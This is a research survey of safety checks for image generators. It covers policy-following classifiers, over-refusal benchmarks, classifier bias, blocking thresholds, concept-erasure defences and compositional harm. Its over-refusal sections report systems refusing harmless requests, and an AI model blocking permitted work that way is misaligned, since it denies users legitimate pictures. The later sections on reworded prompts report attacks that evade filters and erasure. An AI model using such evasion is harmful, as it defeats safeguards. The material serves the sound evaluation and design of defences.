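*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test of policy-following. It pairs each of 265 images with several policies, and nearly every image is allowed under some and forbidden under others. The main score uses pairs of policies with opposite verdicts on the same image, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly under both policies. Random guessing would score about 25%, and a model that ignores the policy would score 0.

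| Model | Single answers right | Both answers right | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% | 0.28 s |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 4.5% | 0.13 s |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 60.2% | 18.6% | 0.12 s |
| Qwen3.5-35B with reasoning | 67.2% | 29.8% | 13.10 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% | 0.16 s |
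| Human reviewers | 89.0% | – | – |

The two specialised moderators at the top did far worse on pairs than random guessing would, which means they almost always gave the same answer whatever the policy said. SafeGuard-VL, which *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) introduced to follow changing policies, scored only 4.0%. The test puts ShieldGemma 2 at a disadvantage because each prompt contains seven policies, while the model is designed for one at a time and was trained on three kinds of harm. Even so, a provider shouldn't assume that rewriting the policy will change what such a model blocks.

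Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs of examples with the same image but different policies. It did best on the kinds of policy it had trained on. On unfamiliar policies, it got 69.9% of individual answers right, compared with 78.3% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Reasoning helped the untrained Qwen model but made it about 110 times slower. When Song and colleagues trained their own models to reason before answering, F1 fell, from 76.9% to 64.6% for the larger one. Reasoning may still help larger models, and OpenAI relies on it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "safety reasoning model", trained to reason about the content policies, that checks every finished picture before the user sees it. It caught 87.3% of the violating images in standard mode and 76.9% in thinking mode.

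The same monitor applies a policy on biological weapons. OpenAI had asked for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and an expert judged a few accurate enough to be of some help. A nudity detector would not flag such an infographic, so the check needs a model that can read the picture and understand its subject.

### Violations nobody asked for

A finished-image check is most useful when neither the user nor the prompt filter had any reason to expect a violation. Helff and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 11,000 images from about 1,100 prompts that ordinary input filters would treat as safe. LlavaGuard classified 20% of the images as unsafe. That rate depends on LlavaGuard's accuracy, but human reviewers agreed with 88% of its ratings in a sample drawn from these images and several other collections.

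In another example, DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures that users hadn't requested. OpenAI found public figures, requested or not, in about 3,500 images from an early trial. The company extended its blocklist of names and added a classifier that removes such images after generation.

An image classifier can also check every image, whether it came from a typed prompt, a rewritten prompt or an edit to an uploaded photograph, and it doesn't need access to the image model's internals. A provider that replaces the image model can keep the classifier, which isn't possible with concept erasure. The provider should still retest the classifier each time, because a change in the generated images can make it less accurate. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers trained on real photographs were less accurate on generated images.

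### What the picture leaves out

A classifier for public figures works because the provider can list the people to look for. No such list exists for private people, so the classifier can't recognise a user's neighbour or tell whether the neighbour agreed to the picture.

Even a more accurate classifier wouldn't reveal intent, because a kind request and a cruel one can produce the same picture. OpenAI's monitor for Images 2.5 uses the request as well as the picture, whereas *ShieldGemma 2* excludes conversations from its scope and examines one picture at a time.

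Other policies depend on where the picture will appear. Song and colleagues' benchmark includes a policy that permits nudity for medical education and a family-safety policy that forbids it everywhere. A model can follow either policy if the provider states it, but it can't tell from an anatomical drawing whether the person who asked for it teaches medicine. Song and colleagues also found that nudity and violence were easier for many models to judge than privacy, brands, regulated goods and writing inside images, where the decision often depends on a small detail.

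### Harmful writing inside images

Early diffusion models could barely produce readable text, so image classifiers could safely ignore it. Current models can produce readable signs, captions and posters, so an otherwise pleasant picture can contain a slur. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem, ToxicBench, in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (AAAI 2026). They used four models to generate images containing offensive words and tested three ways to detect the words. Two were image classifiers, one called MultiHeaded that was trained on unsafe scenes and the other Stable Diffusion's filter. The third used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the words and passed them to a text classifier.

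| Image model | Trained classifier | Stable Diffusion's filter | OCR and text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| FLUX | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |

The trained classifier missed at least five in six images because it had learned to recognize unsafe scenes, and the scenes in these images were harmless. Stable Diffusion's much simpler filter caught more, probably because it uses CLIP, which was trained on captioned images and tends to embed a picture of a written word near the word's meaning.

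OCR did best but still missed 9% of the images from FLUX and half of those from SDXL. It missed them because the image models misspell. The text classifier flagged every one of the words in the prompts, but a slur with one wrong letter no longer matches any word it recognizes, although a person can still read it easily. Some of the missed SDXL images may contain words too garbled to offend anyone. If so, the problem should shrink as image models get better at spelling, and the higher detection rate for FLUX suggests this.

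Kumar and colleagues also point out that a word can be harmless on its own but offensive beside a particular picture, which better spelling won't fix. "Penetrating" is ordinary vocabulary in cybersecurity but takes on a sexual meaning under a suggestive photograph. A system that checks the words and the picture separately will pass both and miss this compositional harm. A vision-language model has a better chance of catching it because it processes the two together, but *ShieldGemma 2* lists such harm as beyond what its detector can handle.

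### Generating first and checking afterwards

A blocked picture takes as much computation to generate as one the user keeps. When someone deliberately tries to make a prohibited picture, the wasted computation is mostly the provider's loss, but a user whose harmless picture is blocked waits the full time and gets nothing.

How long the check takes depends on the model. OpenAI advertises generation in as little as six seconds at low quality. By Song and colleagues' timings, ShieldGemma 2 would add about 2% to that wait for one policy, GPT-5.4 would add about 17%, and Gemini 3 Flash would nearly double it. The smaller version of LlavaGuard takes 0.075 seconds per image. Showing the image gradually as it forms would also let the user see it before it has been checked.

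When the classifier blocks an image, the system can retry the same prompt with different starting noise, or steer the second attempt as DALL·E 3 does, instead of refusing. Suppose a harmless request leads to a violating image 3 times in 10, and the classifier catches 88% of those and never flags a harmless image. Without a retry, 70% of users get a harmless image, 26.4% get no image and 3.6% get a violating one. One automatic retry raises the share who get a harmless image to about 88%, but the classifier can also miss a violation on the second attempt, so the share who see a violating image rises to about 4.6%.

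## Harmless requests that get blocked

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first large test of over-refusal in text-to-image systems. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 harmful ones, in nine categories. One harmless prompt asks for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. DALL·E 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro, a commercial model from Black Forest Labs, refused it, while Google's Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated an image for it.

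### Prompts that only sound risky

Most of the harmless prompts started as chatbot questions that sound dangerous but aren't. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model from Google, turned these questions into descriptions of pictures and wrote the prompts about violence and discrimination directly. It then removed any prompt it classified as harmful. People checked 100 prompts per category, and in every category they agreed with more than 92% of its "harmless" labels. Cheng and colleagues then gave each prompt to another model, Chameleon-7B, eight times and kept those it refused often enough. The refusal rates therefore describe borderline requests, and everyday requests should be refused much less often.

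For the harmful set, Gemini turned harmless prompts into harmful counterparts. The tests used about 200 prompts of each kind per category, or 100 for ChatGPT, which Cheng and colleagues tested by hand. A prompt counted as refused if the system returned no image or a blacked-out one. Three vision-language models also classified the images as harmful or harmless. A harmful prompt "ended safely" if the system refused it or most of the models classified the image as harmless.

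| | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | DALL·E 3, API | Imagen 3 | FLUX1.1-Pro | DALL·E 3, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts refused** | | | | | |
| Privacy of individuals | 0.0% | 7.5% | 36.0% | 14.5% | 88.0% |
| Public facts about organisations | 0.5% | 22.0% | 17.5% | 3.0% | 91.0% |
| Copyright | 0.5% | 5.5% | 9.5% | 3.0% | 47.0% |
| Discrimination | 0.0% | 11.0% | 13.0% | 34.5% | 28.0% |
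| Self-harm | 4.0% | 9.0% | 18.0% | 35.0% | 10.0% |
| Sexual content | 7.5% | 34.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% | 36.5% |
| Illegal activities | 1.5% | 42.5% | 48.0% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Unethical or unsafe acts | 2.5% | 20.0% | 19.5% | 12.5% | 57.0% |
| Violence | 1.5% | 15.0% | 32.5% | 86.5% | 34.0% |
| Average | 2.0% | 18.5% | 29.1% | 35.9% | 51.7% |
| **Harmful prompts, average** | | | | | |
| Refused | 3.0% | 57.2% | 48.6% | 54.6% | 76.3% |
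| Ended safely | 19.5% | 67.4% | 57.5% | 62.2% | 82.5% |

Safer systems tended to refuse more harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental and report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and refusal of harmless prompts, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The averages in the table give a rank correlation of only 0.70, which supports a weaker claim. The higher figure presumably comes from results broken down by category, which is how the paper plots them.

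DALL·E 3 through the API is the main exception to the trade-off. It refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1-Pro and handled harmful ones more safely. So a provider with a better check can improve on both counts. The trade-off is hard to avoid only when a provider makes the same check stricter. Cheng and colleagues had set FLUX1.1-Pro to its strictest level, which probably explains some of its refusals.

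### One image model, two refusal rates

DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of the harmless prompts about individual privacy sent through the API, the interface for developers, and 88% of those sent through ChatGPT. The two DALL·E 3 columns are for the same image model, so the difference came from the checks around it.

ChatGPT refused 93% of the harmful prompts about individual privacy, compared with 55% through the API. But it also refused 88% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. Per 100 prompts of each kind, ChatGPT refused 38 more harmful prompts than the API and about 80 more harmless ones, and harmless prompts are much more common in real traffic.

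Cheng and colleagues suspect that both routes used the same filters, with stricter policies for the general public on ChatGPT. The chat model may also have contributed to the gap, since it could decline requests itself. The two routes refused similar shares of harmless prompts about sexual content and self-harm, so general caution doesn't explain the gap. The tests also included an instruction meant to stop the system from rewriting prompts, a step that might have prevented some refusals.

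The kind of check also affects which harmless prompts get blocked. FLUX1.1-Pro refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3% of those about copyright. Cheng and colleagues attribute its pattern of refusals to a classifier that checks finished images for sexual and violent content. On illegal activities, the model refused more harmless prompts (72.5%) than harmful ones (58.4%), and ChatGPT showed a smaller difference in the same direction. In one pair, a prompt for a video-game scene about planning heroin-smuggling routes was refused, while a prompt for a realistic scene of people charting such routes in a warehouse went through.

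Some of the refusals were probably correct. Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused almost nothing, and the judges rated its images harmful for 10.8% of the harmless prompts overall and 22% of those in the copyright category. An image classifier that blocked those images would have been working as intended. *OVERT* also treats educational use of copyrighted material as harmless, which a cautious provider may not accept.

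### Newer systems

Newer models have replaced all of these systems, and recent figures are scarce. Some of the best come from *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of stereotypes that sent 1,831 short scene descriptions to four models, three times each. A typical one asks for a bride standing beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the requests, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 for 0.3%. Nano Banana 2's failure rate was 44.0% for prompts about race and 29.9% for prompts about religion, which suggests a filter rather than random technical faults.

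These prompts test stereotypes and weren't chosen for sounding risky, so the rates aren't comparable with those from *OVERT*. If anything, a rate of 21.2% is more striking for prompts like these. A vision-language model classified 99.6% of GPT Image 2's images as matching the prompt, so GPT Image 2 didn't achieve its low rate by ignoring requests.

The over-refusal scores OpenAI published in March 2025 for GPT-4o's image generator imply that the complete system wrongly refused 14.4% of acceptable requests in conversations based on human testers' attempts to break it, and 17.0% in machine-written ones. On prompts meant to resemble real use, the figure was 0.7%, so the measured rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. OpenAI's later cards, for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, include no over-refusal rate.

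The API used to be more permissive than ChatGPT, but it may now be stricter. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that the API for GPT Image 2 repeatedly blocks finished images of kinds that ChatGPT will produce. This is only one complaint, so it is weak evidence of a change.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are violating. A check with 88.1% recall and a 10.4% false-positive rate catches 881 of them. It also blocks about 103,900 of the 999,000 harmless requests, or about 118 for every violating request it catches.

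Those two percentages come from OpenAI's test set for DALL·E 3's classifier of sexual images, not from live traffic.

Precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

where $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the share of requests that are violating. The table keeps recall at 88.1% and lowers only the false-positive rate.

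| False-positive rate | Violating requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4% | 881 | 103,896 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 881 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 881 | 100 | 90% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, more than half of the blocks are mistakes. The example also understates the problem, because a provider that raises the threshold to reduce false positives catches fewer violating requests. If only 1 request in 10,000 is violating, only 8% of blocks at that rate are correct. At OpenAI's 4 billion images a week, the same rate would mean about 4 million wrongful blocks a week.

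Precision matters most when a flag has consequences beyond a blocked image. Flags from OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse images can lead to account bans, and Newsroom America reports that one early user, invideo AI, banned someone in a quarter of flagged cases. Each of the remaining cases still needed a decision, though they weren't necessarily false alarms.

### Who gets blocked

At an over-refusal rate of 0.7%, someone who makes 100 harmless requests has about an even chance of being refused at least once, if the errors are random. In practice, these errors are much more common for some subjects and some people.

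The sexual-content filters for DALL·E 3's training data, which removed a disproportionate number of images of women, are an early example. OpenAI suggests two reasons for the imbalance. Public image collections may contain more sexualised pictures of women, in which case the filter removed what it should. The filter may also have learned a bias during training that made it remove harmless pictures. The imbalance alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

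A check on finished images can block harmless requests for pictures of women more often than those for pictures of men, even if it makes no mistakes. OpenAI noticed that DALL·E 3 added suggestive content users hadn't requested, particularly to pictures of women. Suppose a model adds such content for 3% of harmless requests for pictures of women and 1% of those for pictures of men. A perfect classifier would then block the requests for women three times as often. Adjusting the classifier can't fix this, because the image model is what adds the content.

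When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator, it didn't allow edits to realistic photographs of children, so it needed a classifier to tell children from adults. OpenAI deliberately tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases, such as young-looking adults, as children. The classifier recognised 97% of the children in the test set but only 77.6% of the adults. It almost never failed to notice a realistic person, so it must have labelled about a fifth of the adults as children. Those adults would have been unable to edit photographs of themselves.

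Classifiers can also miss harmful images more often for some groups, which leaves those people less protected. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. It therefore missed 2.5 to 4 times as large a share of the images in the Black-tagged group. The gap in real use may differ, depending on how closely the test set resembles real cases. A single overall recall figure would have hidden this gap, and without similar figures from other developers, nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better.

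### Rewriting the request

Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite harmless prompts from two of *OVERT*'s categories, then judged by hand whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. It did for 66.2% of the prompts about sexual content and 44.0% of those about illegal activities.

| System | Sexual content: refused before | Refused after | Illegal activities: refused before | Refused after |
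|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 50.5% | 48.0% | 2.0% |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 36.5% | 7.0% | 74.0% | 3.0% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 62.0% | 41.9% | 72.5% | 46.0% |

Adding a safe context, such as a statement that the picture is for teaching, usually kept the meaning of the request, while replacing the sensitive words often changed it.

Refusal rates alone overstate the benefit of rewriting. Imagen 3 accepted 52% of the original prompts about illegal activities and 98% of the rewritten ones. But only 44% of the rewritten prompts still asked for the same thing, so fewer users could get the picture they wanted. Rewriting did help ChatGPT users in that category. ChatGPT accepted 26% of the original prompts, and 41% to 44% got through with their meaning intact after rewriting. For sexual content, ChatGPT's rate went from 63.5% to between 59% and 66%, so rewriting may not have helped.

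These results suggest rewriting only the prompts that a check has already refused, since rewriting others could change their meaning with no benefit. Showing users the new wording would also let them reject a bad change. Cheng and colleagues tested rewriting only on harmless prompts, so their trial doesn't show how many harmful requests would also get through if rewritten to add reassuring context.

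### A safer image in place of a refusal

A system can also keep the user's request but generate the image again, steering it away from the flagged content, as DALL·E 3 did. This works well when the flagged content appeared by accident, but badly when the picture is meant to show it.

A safer picture is possible more often for some kinds of harm than for others. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 on the larger set of hostile prompts, Sunburst, one of the two models, produced a safe image for 90.4% of the political prompts but only 10.4% of the sexual ones. The system blocked nearly all the remaining images from sexual prompts. A model can often answer a political request with a harmless picture on the same subject, but this is harder with an explicit sexual request.

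This remedy also makes over-refusal harder to measure. *OVERT* counts a refusal only when the user gets no image or a black one. A system that returned a landscape for every risky-sounding request would therefore have a 0% refusal rate. A fair test also has to check whether the image matches the request, as Dai and colleagues did.

### Different thresholds for different harms

A provider can set each threshold by comparing the cost of the two errors. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is violating, $C_m$ the cost of missing a violating request and $C_b$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when $p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_b$, which means when

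$$p > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_m}.$$

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a wrongful block, the provider should block when the probability of a violation is above 10%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. A very low threshold makes sense for sexual images of children, but it is hard to justify for public facts about organisations, where ChatGPT refused 91% of *OVERT*'s harmless prompts. The probabilities have to reflect live traffic, because a classifier calibrated on a test set where half the images break the rules will greatly overstate the probability of a violation for ordinary users.

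Sometimes harmless requests are blocked because the policy is too broad. OpenAI tried to stop DALL·E 3 from drawing any public figure. For GPT-4o, it allowed adult public figures, blocked particular harms such as erotic or hateful images, and let people opt out of being depicted. OpenAI said it made the change to allow for education, history, satire and political speech. Adjusting the threshold on a famous-face detector could not have allowed satire, because the detector would have correctly recognized the public figure's face.

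Changing the threshold also can't help when a check scores harmless requests as high as harmful ones, which may be what happened with illegal activities in *OVERT*. The check then needs better training. For its text moderation model, OpenAI wrote insulting sentences with a blank and filled it with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples of this kind reduced the model's bias "to some degree". It also raised an earlier version's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds.

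## The four positions tested on the same prompts

Most of the results so far come from separate tests, each with its own prompts and detectors. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* allows a more direct comparison because it tests prompt filters, edited models, safety guidance and image classifiers on prompts from one collection, all with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### How the benchmark works

The collection contains 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, ranging from explicit pornography to company logos. The benchmark's developers gathered 12,251 candidates, rewrote them to be clearer and removed near-duplicates. They generated images from each remaining prompt with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 and discarded prompts that failed to produce the intended content. In an automatic check across eight image models, 74.1% of the images from the finished collection were risky, compared with 32.0% for I2P.

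The main score is the risk ratio, the share of prompts for which a judge flags at least one of two generated images. This makes it higher than a per-image rate. If each image had an independent 60% chance of being risky, the risk ratio would be 84%. A defence that halved that chance would lower the ratio only to 51%.

The judge is a small vision-language model. For each prompt, it receives a description of what to look for, such as a masked person looting jewellery. It recognised 91.8% of the risky images in a test.

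Without any safeguard, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an average risk ratio of 79.0%. The newer HiDream and Stable Diffusion 3 reached 90.3% and 92.3%, and the paper concludes that more capable models are riskier. The figure for Stable Diffusion 3 is probably inflated because the developers used that model to select the prompts, but they did not use HiDream to select them.

### Guidance, weight editing and fine-tuning

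The developers tested nine defences on eight of the 14 categories. They set up each method separately for cartoon characters, for political figures, and for sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content as one group.

The table shows risk ratios. The last two columns measure the first job's side effects on ordinary captions. FID here compares the defended model's images with the original model's, so a lower figure means less change. A higher caption match means the images fit their captions better. A dash means the method left the model unusable.

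| Defence | Explicit pornography | Violence | Terrifying content | Illegal acts | Cartoon characters | Political figures | FID | Caption match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.7% | 82.6% | 91.4% | – | 30.97 |
| **Guidance** | | | | | | | | |
| Negative prompt | 85.9% | 24.5% | 48.6% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 66.2% | 15.82 | 29.83 |
| SLD | 87.4% | 17.9% | 39.1% | 32.2% | 64.6% | 64.4% | 14.90 | 29.99 |
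| SAFREE | 87.9% | 23.2% | 47.0% | 34.1% | 54.5% | 67.1% | 17.58 | 29.99 |
| **Weight editing** | | | | | | | | |
| UCE | 61.8% | 37.5% | 73.0% | 43.9% | 54.5% | 23.9% | 16.60 | 29.65 |
| RECE | 39.9% | 20.0% | 51.3% | 29.4% | – | – | 23.05 | 28.35 |
| SPEED | 67.0% | 36.4% | 79.9% | 51.1% | 85.4% | 20.1% | 21.81 | 29.75 |
| **Fine-tuning** | | | | | | | | |
| SafetyDPO | 46.0% | 18.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | – | – | 15.82 | 30.00 |
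| MACE | 19.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 15.3% | 28.1% | 0.5% | 36.52 | 25.08 |
| TRCE | 3.2% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% | 15.7% | 5.9% | 12.11 | 30.48 |

No method was best in every category, partly because the categories differ in how similar their pictures are. TRCE, which retrains layers that control what the model draws, nearly eliminated explicit pictures, which look fairly alike. It still had a risk ratio of 40.1% for illegal acts, whose pictures vary more. A theft alone can involve a mask, a crowbar or a hand in a till.

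Names matter too. UCE and SPEED, which change how the model responds to particular words, both worked much better than guidance on political figures. SPEED did not help with cartoon characters, even though they also have names. One reason may be that the prompts describe the characters as well. The prompt for Elsa from *Frozen* mentions a blonde queen with icy powers, so the model can still draw her from the description alone.

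Guidance cut violence by two thirds or more but hardly reduced explicit pornography. This fits Xiang and colleagues' finding that a keyword list covering several harms weakens guidance against sexual content. The developers gave each guidance method one list for all four kinds of content in the first job.

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, found a similar pattern with I2P prompts. Across seven categories, SLD reduced the share of unsafe images from 27% to 12%, compared with 20% for ESD and 21% for Stable Diffusion's own image filter. But on 200 explicit sexual prompts, ESD removed 97.2% of the nudity and SLD only 29.6%. Guidance (SLD) therefore seems better suited to broad, loosely defined harms, and erasure (ESD) to a narrow one such as nudity.

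### Safe because it is broken

MACE had the lowest risk ratio in four of the six categories, but it also degraded ordinary images the most. Its FID was by far the highest, and its caption match fell from 30.97 to 25.08. A model that ignores part of a prompt may leave out a weapon by accident, and the judge would count that failed image as safe because it only checks for the weapon. Some of MACE's success is probably real, since it was designed to erase many concepts at once, but these scores can't show how much.

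TRCE's results are easier to trust because its ordinary images changed the least and still matched their captions. But a better test of a defence against violent images would also include prompts for related harmless ones, such as a chef with a knife or a fencing match.

### Prompt filters and image classifiers

The developers also tested four filters with the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, first separately and then together. A blocklist and an open-source text classifier check the prompt. A pornography classifier and Q16, which covers a wider range of offensive content, check the finished image. The table gives the risk ratio for 10 of the 14 categories and the average for all 14.

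| Category | No filter | Blocklist | Text classifier | Pornography classifier | Q16 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 17.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Suggestive content | 92.3% | 1.1% | 7.3% | 10.9% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Weapons and conflict | 84.6% | 22.2% | 11.0% | 81.6% | 36.5% | 18.1% |
| Blood | 67.6% | 11.6% | 26.1% | 67.0% | 18.0% | 11.2% |
| Terrifying content | 85.2% | 22.1% | 27.6% | 83.7% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
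| Drugs | 74.1% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 72.6% | 24.7% | 1.0% |
| Theft and robbery | 72.7% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 68.2% | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% | 2.3% |
| Cartoon characters | 82.6% | 3.0% | 58.8% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 3.0% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 17.8% | 30.7% | 91.2% | 75.7% | 17.7% |
| Average | 79.0% | 11.9% | 17.0% | 66.2% | 51.0% | 8.9% |

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* concludes that risk is easier to detect in a prompt than in an image. The blocklist is poor evidence for this because the developers built it from the benchmark's own prompts. According to the supplement, they used the 20 most frequent risky words for most categories and every name that appeared for logos, characters and politicians. A list made before anyone had seen the prompts would miss many more risky prompts.

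The developers also ran no harmless prompts through the filters. The blocklist includes "cash", "store", "ants" and "smoke", so it would presumably block many harmless requests. The text classifier appears to be the one that blocked 35.13% of ordinary photo captions in Qi and colleagues' tests.

The image classifiers were weak baselines. The pornography classifier was not designed to detect content such as burglary, and Q16 misses most pornography. In a separate test, the small vision-language model that later served as the judge recognised 71.0% of risky images when given only general definitions of the categories, compared with 47.9% for Q16 and 17.1% for the pornography classifier. The definitions worked badly for some categories, such as illegal trade, where the model recognised only 2.4% of images. Describing the specific content to look for raised the model's average to 91.8%, but a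 deployed filter would not have such a description for every request.

Four categories allow a direct comparison between filters and changes to the model. For explicit pornography, the text classifier (1.3%) was the best single filter and TRCE (3.2%) was the best change to the model. For cartoon characters, TRCE (15.7%) did far better than the text classifier, the best guidance method and both image classifiers, which all stayed above 50%. MACE was best for terrifying content and political figures, though its damaged images qualify that result.

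### Reworded prompts

To test deliberate evasion, the developers applied five automated rewording methods to 700 of the prompts. The simulated attacker could send prompts and see the results but had no inside knowledge of the model or filters. The table gives average risk ratios.

| Filter | Original prompts | Least successful method | Most successful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 2% | 10% | 64% |
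| Text classifier | 19% | 23% | 52% |
| Pornography classifier | 67% | 71% | 79% |
| Q16 | 47% | 53% | 58% |
| All four | 0% | 3% | 25% |

(The rates for the blocklist and for all four filters on the original prompts are well below those in the previous table, a difference the paper does not explain. Comparisons within this table are safer.)

The blocklist went from the best single filter to one of the worst. Different filters were vulnerable to different attack methods. The method that reached 64% against the blocklist reached only 23% against the text classifier. Risk ratios for the image classifiers were high from the start and rose by only 4 to 12 percentage points, although the paper describes these classifiers as more susceptible to the attacks. An image classifier doesn't read the prompt, so rewording it helps an attacker only if it changes the image.

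Other papers tested guidance and erasure on prompts designed to get past safeguards. The table below combines results from Park et al. and Meng et al., who both used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each figure is the share of attempts that produced unsafe images.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell, nudity (Park) | MMA, nudity (Park) | Ring-A-Bell, nudity (Meng) | Ring-A-Bell, violence (Meng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
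| None | 79.7% | 96.2% | 81% | 96% |
| SLD | 64.6% | 93.6% | 82% | 70% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 60.3% | – | – |
| ESD | 45.6% | 62.7% | 21% | 86% |
| UCE | 11.4% | 41.4% | – | – |
| SafePatch | – | – | 6% | 24% |

Erasure held up better than SLD against sexual prompts in both papers. ESD did little against violence, perhaps because researchers usually apply it to nudity. UCE's 11.4% calls for the same caution as MACE's scores, because UCE's images matched their prompts less closely than any other method's in that test.

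SafePatch, Meng and colleagues' own method, leaves the image model unchanged and trains a second network to add a correction to each noise prediction. Its training images had to pass a check by NudeNet, which was also used in scoring the results, so the comparison somewhat favours SafePatch.

### Two harmless things in one picture

The prompts in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* are recognisably risky. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied compositional harm, where no single part of the request is objectionable but the combination is. Their benchmark, TwoHamsters, has 20,073 prompts built on 51 pairs of concepts. One of the milder pairs is a child and an arcade, which they interpret as underage gambling.

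About 5,900 of the prompts combine the two concepts of a pair, and most of the others ask for one concept alone. A model can avoid a harmful combination by drawing something safe, or simply by failing to draw both things. Zhang and colleagues' measures separate the two. If $a$ is the share of prompts for which the model draws both concepts, and $d$ is the share of those images that are still safe, the overall defence rate is

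$$D = 1 - a\,(1 - d).$$

The table shows six of the 13 models they tested.

| Model | Overall defence rate ($D$) | Both concepts drawn ($a$) | Safe when both are drawn ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 58.54% | 48.59% | 14.67% |
| SDXL | 28.45% | 76.78% | 6.81% |
| GPT Image 2 | 15.95% | 87.75% | 4.22% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 9.45% | 93.43% | 3.09% |
| CogView4 | 7.82% | 94.43% | 2.39% |
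| FLUX.1 | 1.57% | 99.35% | 0.93% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks safest mainly because it failed to draw both concepts more than half the time. If it had drawn them as reliably as FLUX.1 and kept its own value of $d$, its defence rate would have been about 15%. Better image models are therefore more exposed to this kind of harm because they more reliably draw what the user asks for.

FLUX.1's 1.57% defence rate makes the problem look slightly worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues used FLUX.1 to screen the prompts and kept those that produced images with the right concepts and the intended harm, so its defence rate was almost guaranteed to be very low. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and CogView4 are fairer examples, and they still defended against fewer than 10% of the prompts.

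The labels are also debatable. The pairs labeled unsafe include a meteor with the Earth, a city with garbage, and children with an arcade, where children play every day. Many providers would allow these pictures, so some of the "failures" reflect a stricter policy than the model's developer adopted.

Combining two uploaded pictures, or adding one concept to a picture of the other, produced fewer harmful images. GPT Image 2's defence rate rose to 33.20% for combined pictures and 69.89% for edits. Much of the improvement for edits came from failed attempts, since both concepts appeared only 41.19% of the time. When both appeared, 26.90% of the images were safe.

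### Why every position has the same blind spot

Zhang and colleagues ran existing filters on harmful combinations from FLUX.1 and on a smaller set of safe images. The false-positive rates below follow from the accuracy and precision figures in their paper.

| Check | What it reads | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Prompt | 83.07% | 35% |
| Q16 | Image | 52.93% | 1% |
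| LlavaGuard | Image | 46.86% | 1% |
| PerspectiveVision | Image | 24.74% | 1% |
| MultiHeaded | Image | 21.46% | 1% |
| Pornography classifier | Image | 0.60% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Image | 0.00% | 0% |
| Text classifier and Q16 | Both | 92.10% | 35% |

The text classifier had high recall, but it also flagged about a third of the safe samples. The wording of the prompts may also have raised its recall, because the language model that wrote them was instructed to bring out the harm, and some prompts may hint at it. The joint check in the last row processes the prompt and the image separately, so it can't account for how one changes the meaning of the other.

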